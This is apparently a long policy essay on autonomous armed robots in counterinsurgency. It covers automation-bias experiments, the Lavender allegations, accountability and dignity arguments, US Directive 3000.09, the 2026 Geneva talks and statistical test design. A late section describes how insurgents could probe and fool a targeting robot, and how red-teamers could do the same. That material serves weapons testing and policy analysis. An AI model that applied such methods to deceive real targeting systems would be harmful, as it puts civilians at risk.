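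*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the choices procurement officials and contractors made while developing the software, without denying that people in the field made mistakes. The two explanations are largely compatible, since Hawley himself complains that the automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement, which was a design choice.

The Army has since added more oversight of decisions to fire, and it teaches crews to question the system's output. But the crews still have an easier problem than the soldier at the post, because an aircraft and a ballistic missile move very differently.

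### How often people accept bad advice

Two accidents can't show how common this sort of trust is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the wings and tail, then judged ten pictures with seven or ten seconds for each. After most of their answers, they received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

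Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, because they had got only about 53% of their practice pictures right, barely better than chance.

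In a newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the mistakes directly. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with good advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the statistical model estimates that the rates were about 8% and 18%.

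Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experiment described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging if the description is true. Their training may explain the results, but they also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But the number of trials suggests that this figure includes cases where people already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

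Over-reliance would probably be more common with an armed robot than in these tests. Participants chose an answer before they saw the advice, while a soldier is likely to see the software's label first. The advice was also often wrong, which gave participants a reason to be careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people over-rely on a machine more when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A soldier whose robot has been right for 200 nights may therefore be more likely to miss its next mistake. The experiments also could not test what people miss when the software gives no alert.

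The value of human approval depends on how many of the software's mistakes the person catches. If the software wrongly selects 20 groups of farmers as targets over several years, a soldier who catches 70% of these mistakes will approve attacks on six groups. A soldier who has come to trust the software and catches only 10% will approve attacks on 18. In both cases, the army could truthfully report that a person had approved every attack.

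### Lavender

The best-known allegations that officers approved attacks without real review concern Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly scored people in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers claimed that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. That check reveals very little about whether he is a fighter. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through all 37,000 in about five working weeks.

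The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it didn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the main responsibility lies with whoever decided how much certainty was enough, rather than with a hurried reviewer. They argue similarly that when any army's procedures instruct soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault.

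No public record seems to show which account is right. Even the 10% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whom the officers counted as militants, since the ICRC and the United States would classify many people who work for an armed group differently.

### Whether anyone can answer for a machine's mistake

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the responsibility gap, which Matthias had described for machines that learn, to autonomous weapons. He held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that if an autonomous weapon wrongly killed people, neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine could be held responsible, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

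*Somebody must be answerable for the deaths.* A state is legally responsible for violations by its armed forces, and may owe compensation even if no court convicts an individual. This gives a bereaved family someone to claim from, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, because compensation from a state doesn't hold any individual responsible. Existing weapons may not meet his standard either. Miller gives the example of a satellite-guided bomb that hits a civilian building because of an unexpected fault. Perhaps nobody is guilty in that case, but few people conclude that armies should never use guided bombs.

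Programmers can't predict everything an autonomous machine will do. If they warn the army of this, some of the responsibility passes from them to whoever heard the warning and deployed the machine anyway. If they hid bad test results, they remain answerable for that.

The commander is answerable for an attack even when the machine chose the target, because the commander chose to release the machine in that place with those settings. Suppose a company commander lets the robot fire whenever its software estimates the probability of bomb-laying at 0.75 or more. If the estimates are accurate, up to a quarter of the groups it shoots may be farmers. The commander can't know in advance when the robot will shoot farmers, but has accepted that risk each night it is used.

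Command responsibility also makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Miller would apply this to autonomous weapons by requiring commanders to train the soldiers who use the weapons, limit the weapons' use and have someone investigate unexpected attacks. The first accident might be unforeseeable, but a commander who did nothing about it would struggle to argue that the next one was also unforeseeable.

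One weakness of this reply is that the legal doctrine concerns crimes by subordinates. A machine can't commit a crime, so a court might have to extend the doctrine to cover machines. Software that learns can also fail in many ways that haven't been seen before. Miller acknowledges that investigators often can't work out why an AI system did something, and thinks that commanders who can't find out may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

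*The machine isn't answerable, because it can't suffer punishment.* Hardly anyone disputes this. Heller thinks it is a mistake to look for a decision by the machine, because the weapon only carries out rules that people have given it. He quotes a later article in which Sparrow conceded that a robot might be seen as a tool one person uses to try to kill someone whose identity nobody yet knows.

Together these replies close much of the gap, at least where commanders knew the risks. But they depend on an army that investigates its own mistakes. After the Uruzgan attack, command posts were slow to report the likely civilian deaths, even though people had made every decision in the attack.

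### Dignity

Some critics would object even if a named officer answered for every shot. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine decide whether to use force on someone may mean treating that person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting".

The premise of this argument is that a killing can respect the victim's dignity only if the killer recognises the victim as a human being. Heller replies that much of modern war would fail this test. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't know whom it is killing, and neither does an artillery crew firing at a position that radar has located. He adds that attackers don't know the names of the people they kill in signature strikes either. A critic could answer that some of these attacks are also wrong, and many people object to signature strikes. Heller's examples therefore show that the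 objection also applies to other weapons, without refuting it.

The argument also assumes that no human recognises the victim when a machine fires. Heller answers that people choose which kinds of target the machine will attack, and that they can understand the gravity of that choice as well as a commander who orders a bombardment can. This is less convincing in a village, because an officer who decides in the afternoon to authorise attacks on "anyone planting explosives" hasn't thought about the boy who turns up with a spade that night. A soldier who has to approve the shot will at least see him, though perhaps only as a shape on a thermal image.

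In another version of the objection, the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites data about drone killings in Yemen to argue that people suffer more when machines target them than when soldiers do. Heller points out that people were flying those drones, and that someone about to die can't know whether a person or a program fired the missile. Some victims might even prefer a machine, because they wouldn't suffer the anguish of pleading with someone who could spare them but won't. The objection could still apply to relatives, who may learn afterwards whether a person or a machine made the decision.

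Heller concedes that no one can refute the dignity argument for people who accept its premises. But those premises would rule out an autonomous weapon even if it killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do. Heller thinks most people would reject that conclusion, and he quotes Sparrow's view that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for such weapons regardless of other ethical concerns.

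### When people make things worse

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and keeps calm. Real soldiers are often exhausted, angry or, as perhaps in Kunar, frightened. In November 2005 a roadside bomb killed an American Marine at Haditha in Iraq, and other Marines then killed 24 Iraqi civilians. The Marines said they had come under fire, but many people regard the killings as revenge.

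Defenders of human control reply that people can also feel compassion. Heller argues that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion prevents. This is plausible but hard to measure, because a soldier's decision not to shoot a boy with a spade is seldom reported.

The risk that a person will act out of fear or revenge is a stronger reason not to let a person fire alone than not to require a person's approval for a shot the robot has already checked against its own rules. If both have to agree, an angry soldier can't make the robot shoot someone its rules protect. Fatigue is harder to guard against, since a tired soldier may approve a bad shot without checking it properly. People can also be wrong when they overrule a machine, as the crew of the *Vincennes* were when they disregarded correct information about the airliner.

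### Who is placed to judge the campaign

A soldier who is calm, alert and suspicious of the software may still be badly placed to judge whether a shot serves the campaign, because a soldier at a post sees only one stretch of road during one watch. Suppose soldiers across the district approve twelve attacks in a month, all lawful and all on real bomb-layers, and nine of them kill men from the same clan. Each soldier has approved only one or two and has no reason to notice the pattern, but the clan will notice it and may conclude that the government is at war with them.

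A headquarters that sees all twelve reports could also notice the pattern and withdraw permission to fire near certain villages, or require a senior officer's approval for another attack on that clan. This fits Miller's view that commanders have legal duties because they control the whole operation rather than each shot. But a headquarters is too far away to know who is digging in the ditch.

It would therefore make sense to divide the decision. The headquarters, after talking to the officials who run the campaign, would decide whether any shooting near this village was acceptable tonight. The soldier would decide whether these three people were laying a bomb. Either could refuse, and the soldier's refusal should count even if the headquarters has said yes, because mission command relies on people on the spot to notice what a plan has missed. No one seems to have published a test of this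 arrangement with an armed robot.

It would also be slower and would depend on news arriving in time. In the example of the elders' talks, the robot had already lost its link, so headquarters could not have withdrawn its permission to fire. A robot that needed the soldier's approval would not have fired that night anyway.

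## The rules that govern autonomous weapons today

No treaty requires a headquarters and a soldier to share the decision to fire, or a person to approve each shot. After more than ten years of talks in Geneva, governments have agreed on some principles for autonomous weapons but not on binding rules. An army that leaves an autonomous robot beside a road must therefore follow the general law of war, human rights law in some places, and its own government's policy.

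### Existing law in a war against insurgents

The Geneva Conventions mostly cover wars between states. A war between a government and insurgents is a *non-international armed conflict*, even if foreign troops are helping the government, and far fewer treaty rules apply to it. Common Article 3, which appears in all four conventions, protects people taking no part in the fighting, including prisoners and the wounded. Additional Protocol II of 1977 forbids attacks on civilians, but it covers only conflicts in which the insurgents are organised and control some territory. The protocol has no explicit rule on proportionality, and the United States has never ratified it.

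Customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, fills most of these gaps. Most governments accept that distinction, proportionality and precautions bind them in civil wars too. But custom's requirements are easier to dispute than a treaty's.

Insurgents must also obey the law of war, so one who bombs a market commits a war crime, just as a soldier would. But insurgents get little in return for obeying. A government can try a captured insurgent for murder or treason even if he attacked only soldiers, whereas in a war between states, the enemy can't prosecute a captured soldier merely for having fought. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups could increasingly acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A ban might make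 such weapons harder to buy, but it probably wouldn't deter a group that already attacks civilians.

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review each new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not joined, though the United States reviews its weapons anyway as a matter of policy. For an armed robot, the result of a review would depend heavily on where the robot is used, since the same configuration may be lawful on an empty border track but unlawful beside a market. Software also makes it harder to say what counts as a new weapon, because a robot retrained on recent video may behave differently from the one the lawyers reviewed.

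Human rights law applies when violence is too sporadic to count as an armed conflict. Many lawyers think it also governs policing during an armed conflict, for example when soldiers run a checkpoint or break up a riot. The United States, however, has long resisted applying its main human rights treaty to its forces abroad. Under the UN's 1990 principles on police firearms, officers may shoot to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they normally have to give a warning first.

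If the three people at the roadside are planting a bomb, the law of war may permit the robot to shoot them without warning. Under policing rules the shot would almost certainly be unlawful, because nobody is due on the road for hours and engineers can deal with the bomb at daybreak. Sending engineers was also the best option in the earlier calculation, so in this case policing rules suit the campaign better than the law of war. Which rules apply may depend on how much fighting there has been in the country recently, and the robot's camera can't show that.

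### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It sets conditions for developing and using them but doesn't ban any kind, including those that target people. As an internal order, it binds soldiers and defence officials but not the CIA, which carried out most of the American drone strikes in Pakistan, or the army of a country that the United States is helping.

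The directive doesn't define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that it requires, but its testing requirements are more concrete. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. They must also show that it will complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more input from the operator.

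This duty is narrower than following a commander's intent, as soldiers use the term. It mainly concerns the limits of an engagement, so a robot that shoots bomb-layers on the assigned road during the assigned hours could fulfill it regardless of how the shooting affects the district. A robot can also break off an engagement only if it can detect that it is about to exceed a limit, and it would not detect that on the night of the elders' talks.

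The definition of an *unintended engagement* covers force against people whom commanders or operators did not intend to target, and civilian harm beyond what is consistent with the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A lawful strike could therefore count as unintended if the commander wants fewer civilian deaths than the law allows, as McChrystal did in Afghanistan.

But if the robot kills three real bomb-layers and nobody else, it has hit the sort of people its commander released it to hit. The government's promise at noon may have changed what the commander wanted, but it is unclear whether the definition covers a change of mind that never reached the machine. The directive also requires designers only to reduce the risk of an unintended engagement to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it notes that this doesn't mean never attacking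 anything.

### Taking the roadside robot through the review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

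Whether the company's robot needs this review depends on how it selects targets and what it attacks:

| Version of the robot | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Fires only at people a soldier has selected, and has no other mode | No |
| The same robot with a mode in which it selects people itself | Yes |
| Shoots down drones attacking the company's post, under supervision | No |
| Shoots people approaching the post, under supervision | Yes |
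| Stalls truck engines with radio waves, without supervision | No |
| Already approved for an empty border strip, now moving to a village road | Yes, if the new use is substantially different |

The exemptions from senior review for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on objects, so an autonomous weapon built to kill people can't qualify. A semi-autonomous version is exempt, but it still has to meet the human-judgment standard, go through testing and pass a legal review. Officials also have to document their reasons for treating a weapon as exempt.

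Suppose the Army wants the robot to choose its own targets among people digging beside the road. Before development, the three officials must verify that the design allows human judgment, stays within the commander's limits and minimises failures. They must also check that test plans exist, that lawyers have done a preliminary review, and that any AI complies with the Pentagon's ethical principles.

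Officials also check whether the design and planned use account for risks to people who aren't targets, in a way consistent with the commander's intent. This would probably be the hardest check for the robot to pass. The officials could reasonably ask how many of the people who dig there at night are farmers. In response, the Army might have to restrict the robot to a road closed to civilians, where it would be much less useful against insurgents who live in villages.

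The first review accepts plans, but by the second the Army must have shown that soldiers can understand and control the robot, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unexpected. Testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to fool it. Somebody must also be watching for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. A new schedule for the farmers' water might be such a change, but the monitors would have to hear about it to notice.

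Once the robot is in service, commanders can't use it outside the terms of its approval. It needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. Moving it from an empty desert to a village would surely require one, but moving it from one valley to the next might not, even if the second valley has different clans and rules about water.

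When the military need is urgent, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Insurgents can create such a need quickly, as they did in Iraq with roadside bombs. The waiver covers only the senior review. The law of war and the requirements for testing and human judgment would still apply, but no one at the top of the Pentagon would have to check that the Army had met them.

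Neither review requires the officials to consider whether killing this kind of person would help a campaign. This is partly reasonable, because they approve a design for use in many places and can't know about talks in a particular village. The directive leaves such judgements to commanders, who must use the weapon with "appropriate care" and follow the law and their rules of engagement.

### American policy in 2026

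The directive may soon change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on national security from early June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon seems not to have publicly reissued the directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

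In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that a new chapter on the future of targeting suggests the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. It includes new material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames.

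A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That may well describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. An autonomous weapon that passed both reviews could lawfully select and attack people without anyone approving each attack. The doctrine chapter describes what the armed forces may need in future, but doesn't order them to field such a weapon.

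The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to be partly operational, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and win the "cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than the United States does. That is a sensible aim against an army with expensive tanks, but in a counterinsurgency even a cheap drone can do great harm if it kills the wrong man. The planners want the command to have some of a military service's powers, including over buying equipment, and the Pentagon will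 need legislation to establish it.

Suppliers can set limits too, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. Anthropic, an AI company with a Pentagon contract for its Claude models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and that a private company shouldn't decide which military operations were acceptable. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

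Both sides had a point. A manufacturer may know better than a general how often its software fails, but voters can't remove the manufacturer. A supplier's limit is a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can buy from another supplier. Anthropic's limit wouldn't have prevented a soldier from approving a bad target that Claude had suggested.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase chosen to leave open whether the result would be a treaty. The group adopted the elements in September 2026, after stopping the clock on its last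 day to gain time.

The following week, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirm that humanitarian law applies to it. They require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and include measures on risk reduction and accountability. People must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect from it.

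The group spent much of the last day on the definition. A draft from the previous December, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained before the group adopted the final version that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

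The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends partly on intention, because it covers weapons "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone that could carry out a whole attack alone, but whose operator currently approves each target, might therefore be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but autonomous under the one in Geneva. But both the Pentagon and the chair's explanation distinguish a specific group of targets from a class of targets. Ten men whom a patrol has just watched leave a village could be a specific group, while "armed men on motorcycles" is a class.

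The final text is weaker than the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to ethics and to a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also now covers only humanitarian law, not all international law. The narrower scope could matter a good deal in a counterinsurgency, because the stricter rules on policing come from human rights law.

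The draft had also included assurances that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, which Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep. At the preparatory meeting, France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission among the matters that still needed work, along with legal reviews of modified weapons. The United States also said these reviews needed more work.

### Two more years of talks

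The review conference in November had to decide what to do with these elements. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

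The number of states that support a treaty depends on what counts as support. In September, 76 states backed moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. By November, about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The Red Cross reports that 163 states backed an October resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. But that resolution was in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, and it doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate.

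Treaty supporters think delay will let armies come to depend on the weapons before any rules exist. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners call for negotiations with a deadline because a few states have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block progress. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disagreements.

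Russia answered that existing law is enough. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could improve compliance with humanitarian law. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, through expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. According to the news reports from November, both countries opposed a binding agreement. Singapore hopes for binding rules eventually, but warned that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states best able to build these weapons.

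Several other governments with long experience of fighting insurgents are also cautious. India argued for further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology or ignoring states' different security situations. Israel opposed the plan for binding rules in November. Turkey, whose drones fly over Mali, recorded the most detailed reservations. It doesn't want a binding treaty on these weapons, and it accepted the elements only on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant human control. It also refused to acknowledge that the parts of the text using "must" reflect settled customary law. Because Turkey hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, that refusal leaves it more room to dispute which rules bind it.

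Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves, as many countries did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would avoid the consensus rule but would probably leave out the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons against insurgents. A new protocol to the existing convention might not cover wars against insurgents. The convention's parties extended it to civil wars in 2001, but they allowed later protocols to exclude such wars.

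### The Red Cross proposal in a village

In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning inherently military objects such as tanks and radars. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

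This would rule out nearly every autonomous attack in a counterinsurgency. Insurgents own few tanks, and most of their equipment becomes a military objective only because of how they use it. A farmhouse is a lawful target while it holds rockets, and so is a pickup truck while it carries fighters, but neither is military by nature. An autonomous weapon could perhaps still destroy a mortar or a captured armoured vehicle. The roadside robot could still watch, raise the alarm, and fire at people a soldier had selected.

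The proposal is attractive for operations in a village because it removes the judgements that are hardest for software, such as whether someone digging is a farmer. It also doesn't depend on every commander choosing the right settings. But it would forbid even autonomous attacks on people that would kill fewer civilians than the alternative, as in Wood's example of sending a drone into an enemy headquarters instead of bombing it. Such cases seem rarer in a counterinsurgency than in other wars, since insurgents seldom gather in headquarters that an army can find.

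### Lawful shots that damage the campaign

These rules largely determine whom the robot may attack and, if it is American, who has to approve it first. They have much less to do with whether a permitted shot would help the campaign. Proportionality seems to come closest, but the civilian harm it weighs doesn't normally include resentment or a brother's decision to join the insurgents. A lawyer might argue that likely recruits reduce the attack's military advantage, but that advantage has to be "concrete and direct", while recruits may appear months later and for several reasons. If the robot shoots three real bomb-layers with nobody else nearby, no civilian harm is expected, so proportionality doesn't restrict the attack.

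The Geneva discussions have treated insurgencies mainly as a legal problem. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament research institute held workshops during the September session on realistic scenarios, including civil wars, each with questions about humanitarian law. Diplomats have good reason to focus on the law, because governments that can't agree on binding rules for these weapons are even less likely to agree on how to win civilian support.

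The law lets commanders hold fire even when a shot would be lawful. They can forbid all shooting near the village during the talks, and the American directive would require the robot's designers to make it obey that limit or stop. But the directive doesn't require commanders to set such a limit.

The Red Cross proposal would prevent the robot from killing the three bomb-layers that night without a human selecting them. But a soldier at the post who hadn't heard about the talks could still select them and let the robot fire, which would be lawful but could end the talks.

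## Testing a system against intent, and the gaps in doctrine

A tester who checked only whether that shot was lawful would pass both the soldier and the robot. Before an army lets a weapon decide when to fire, it needs evidence that the weapon rarely attacks the wrong people and that its attacks on the right people help the campaign. Trials can provide fairly good evidence of how often it attacks the wrong people, if the army runs enough of them in conditions like those where it will use the weapon, but evidence of how the attacks affect the campaign is much harder to get.

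### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that its roadside robot fires wrongly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, where an encounter means a person or group coming into view. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a wrongful shot is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.001, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 encounters. A robot that only just missed the standard would be unlikely to complete about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A test plan that allows one mistake needs about 4,740 trials, and a plan that allows two needs about 6,300.

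A good robot may also fail:

| True rate of wrongful shots | Chance of 2,995 trials without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

Even a robot ten times better than the standard would fail the test about a quarter of the time. Its makers would then have reason to call the one mistake a fluke and ask for another try. If the testers keep agreeing, a bad robot will eventually pass too.

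How serious a wrongful-attack rate of 1 in 1,000 is depends on what the testers count. Suppose they count every group the robot sees, and it sees ten groups a night and fires at one in a hundred. It would then average one wrongful attack every hundred nights, and a tenth of its attacks would be wrongful. Fifty such robots in a district would together average one wrongful attack every two nights.

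The trials must also be independent, which is easy to overlook. If the testers film 100 encounters in each of 30 villages, they have 3,000 clips, but the clips from one village show many of the same people, tools and ditches. Survey statisticians adjust for this with a formula:

effective trials = clips ÷ (1 + (clips per village − 1) × similarity)

The similarity is 0 if clips from one village are no more alike than clips from different villages, and 1 if a single clip predicts all the others from its village. Even at a similarity of 0.1, the 3,000 clips provide only as much information as about 275 independent trials. A perfect score would then show only that the robot fires wrongly in fewer than about 1 in 90 encounters.

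### Why a good result goes out of date

The trials are evidence about one version of the software. An update that makes the robot better at recognising rifles might make it worse at recognising sickles. Testers can replay old recordings through the new version in an afternoon and look at every decision that changes. But engineers who know the recordings will tend to adjust the software to suit them, so the testers should keep some of them secret. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted if the robot had switched on its light.

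A test result from one district may not hold in another, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the robot fires wrongly in 1 in 10,000 encounters with people walking past, and in 1 in 100 encounters with people digging. Where diggers make up 1% of encounters, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,000, which easily meets the standard. In a second district in irrigation season, diggers might make up 20% of encounters, which would raise the rate to about 1 in 480. Tests in the first district would probably not have revealed this, because 3,000 encounters there would include only about 30 with diggers. Testers should therefore set a standard for each kind of encounter, but 3,000 encounters with diggers might take years to collect.

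### An enemy who chooses the encounters

These calculations assume that encounters arrive more or less at random, but insurgents can choose theirs. If a bomb-layer discovers a weakness in the robot that would come up by chance once in 10,000 encounters, he can exploit it every night.

An insurgent could learn the robot's rules cheaply by paying a boy to dig at different distances from the road, with different tools, while someone watches to see when the robot turns its gun. Under the rules the company gave its robot earlier, nobody more than 50 metres from the road is a target, so the man with the detonator would soon learn to sit at 60 metres.

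Insurgents could also try to make the robot fire at the wrong people. If they work out that a metal cylinder beside a hole raises its estimate of hostility, they can leave empty cylinders along a ditch before farmers come to clear it. Insurgents may gain more from a film of dead farmers than from planting a bomb, whereas an army fighting another army mostly has to worry about the enemy escaping its weapons.

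One defence is to make the robot less predictable in ways that don't affect whom it may shoot, such as varying when it switches on the light, when it calls the soldier, and where it watches from. The rules on firing would have to stay predictable to the commander, so some insurgents would eventually work them out. Testers could also hire people who know the district to spend a month trying to fool the robot. That would produce a list of tricks and how long each took to find, which may be more useful to a commander than an error rate.

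The army can change the software after each trick, but every change makes some of the earlier test evidence less relevant. Current Pentagon plans make this harder to avoid. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the defense secretary said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Adapting quickly makes sense against jamming, which can make a drone useless within weeks. It is riskier for software that decides whether someone is a farmer, unless testing can keep up.

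### Safety, law and purpose

A safety test checks whether the weapon works as its designers intended. Testers can measure whether it stays in its area, stops when ordered and holds its fire when the link fails. A legal test also requires knowing what each target actually was, and it requires some judgement because lawyers may disagree about whether the precautions were feasible. But lawyers can usually assess an attack from what the attacker knew at the time.

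A test of *service to intent* would check whether the attack did what the commander wanted it to do for the campaign, but there is no settled way to measure this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (War on the Rocks, 2025), written by a former official whose office rewrote the American directive, describes the directive's two senior reviews as a simple checklist to make sure a weapon works as it should and follows American law. Both checks are necessary, but the robot that shot three real bomb-layers during the elders' talks might pass them.

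The obvious measure is what happens in the village afterwards, but this takes months to appear and has many causes. A rough calculation shows how large a trial would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of villages, researchers need about this many in each group:

16 × (spread ÷ difference)²

Suppose villages average five insurgent attacks a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the robot's shots raise the average to six. To detect that increase, researchers would need 16 × 5², or 400, villages where the robot fires and another 400 where it doesn't. To show that the shots caused the increase, they would also have to choose at random where the robot fires, which no decent army would do.

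### Tests that armies could run now

Since nobody can measure the effect of one shot on a campaign, the best substitute is probably to check whether the machine chooses as informed commanders would. This can show whether the machine responds to the facts the commanders care about, but not whether the commanders are right.

Written scenarios require the fewest resources for this kind of test. Each would come in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether the elders' talks have begun. Several commanders and people who know the district would each decide separately whether to fire, wait, ask for information or send engineers. The system's answer should change when the commanders' answers do, but not when only the wording changes.

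The scoring needs some care. If a colonel fires in one scenario out of ten, a machine that never fires will agree with him 90% of the time. A common correction, called Cohen's kappa, is

(agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the machine that never fires, the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so its score is 0. Testers should calculate the same score between pairs of commanders. If two colonels score only 0.4 with each other, testers can't reasonably expect a machine to score 0.9 with both.

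Simulation can test things that a written scenario can't, such as what happens when permission to fire ends while the robot is aiming. Testers could withdraw permission at random moments, delay the message or cut the link, and record how long the robot remains able to fire. The results would provide little evidence about resentment, though, because the villagers would also be simulated.

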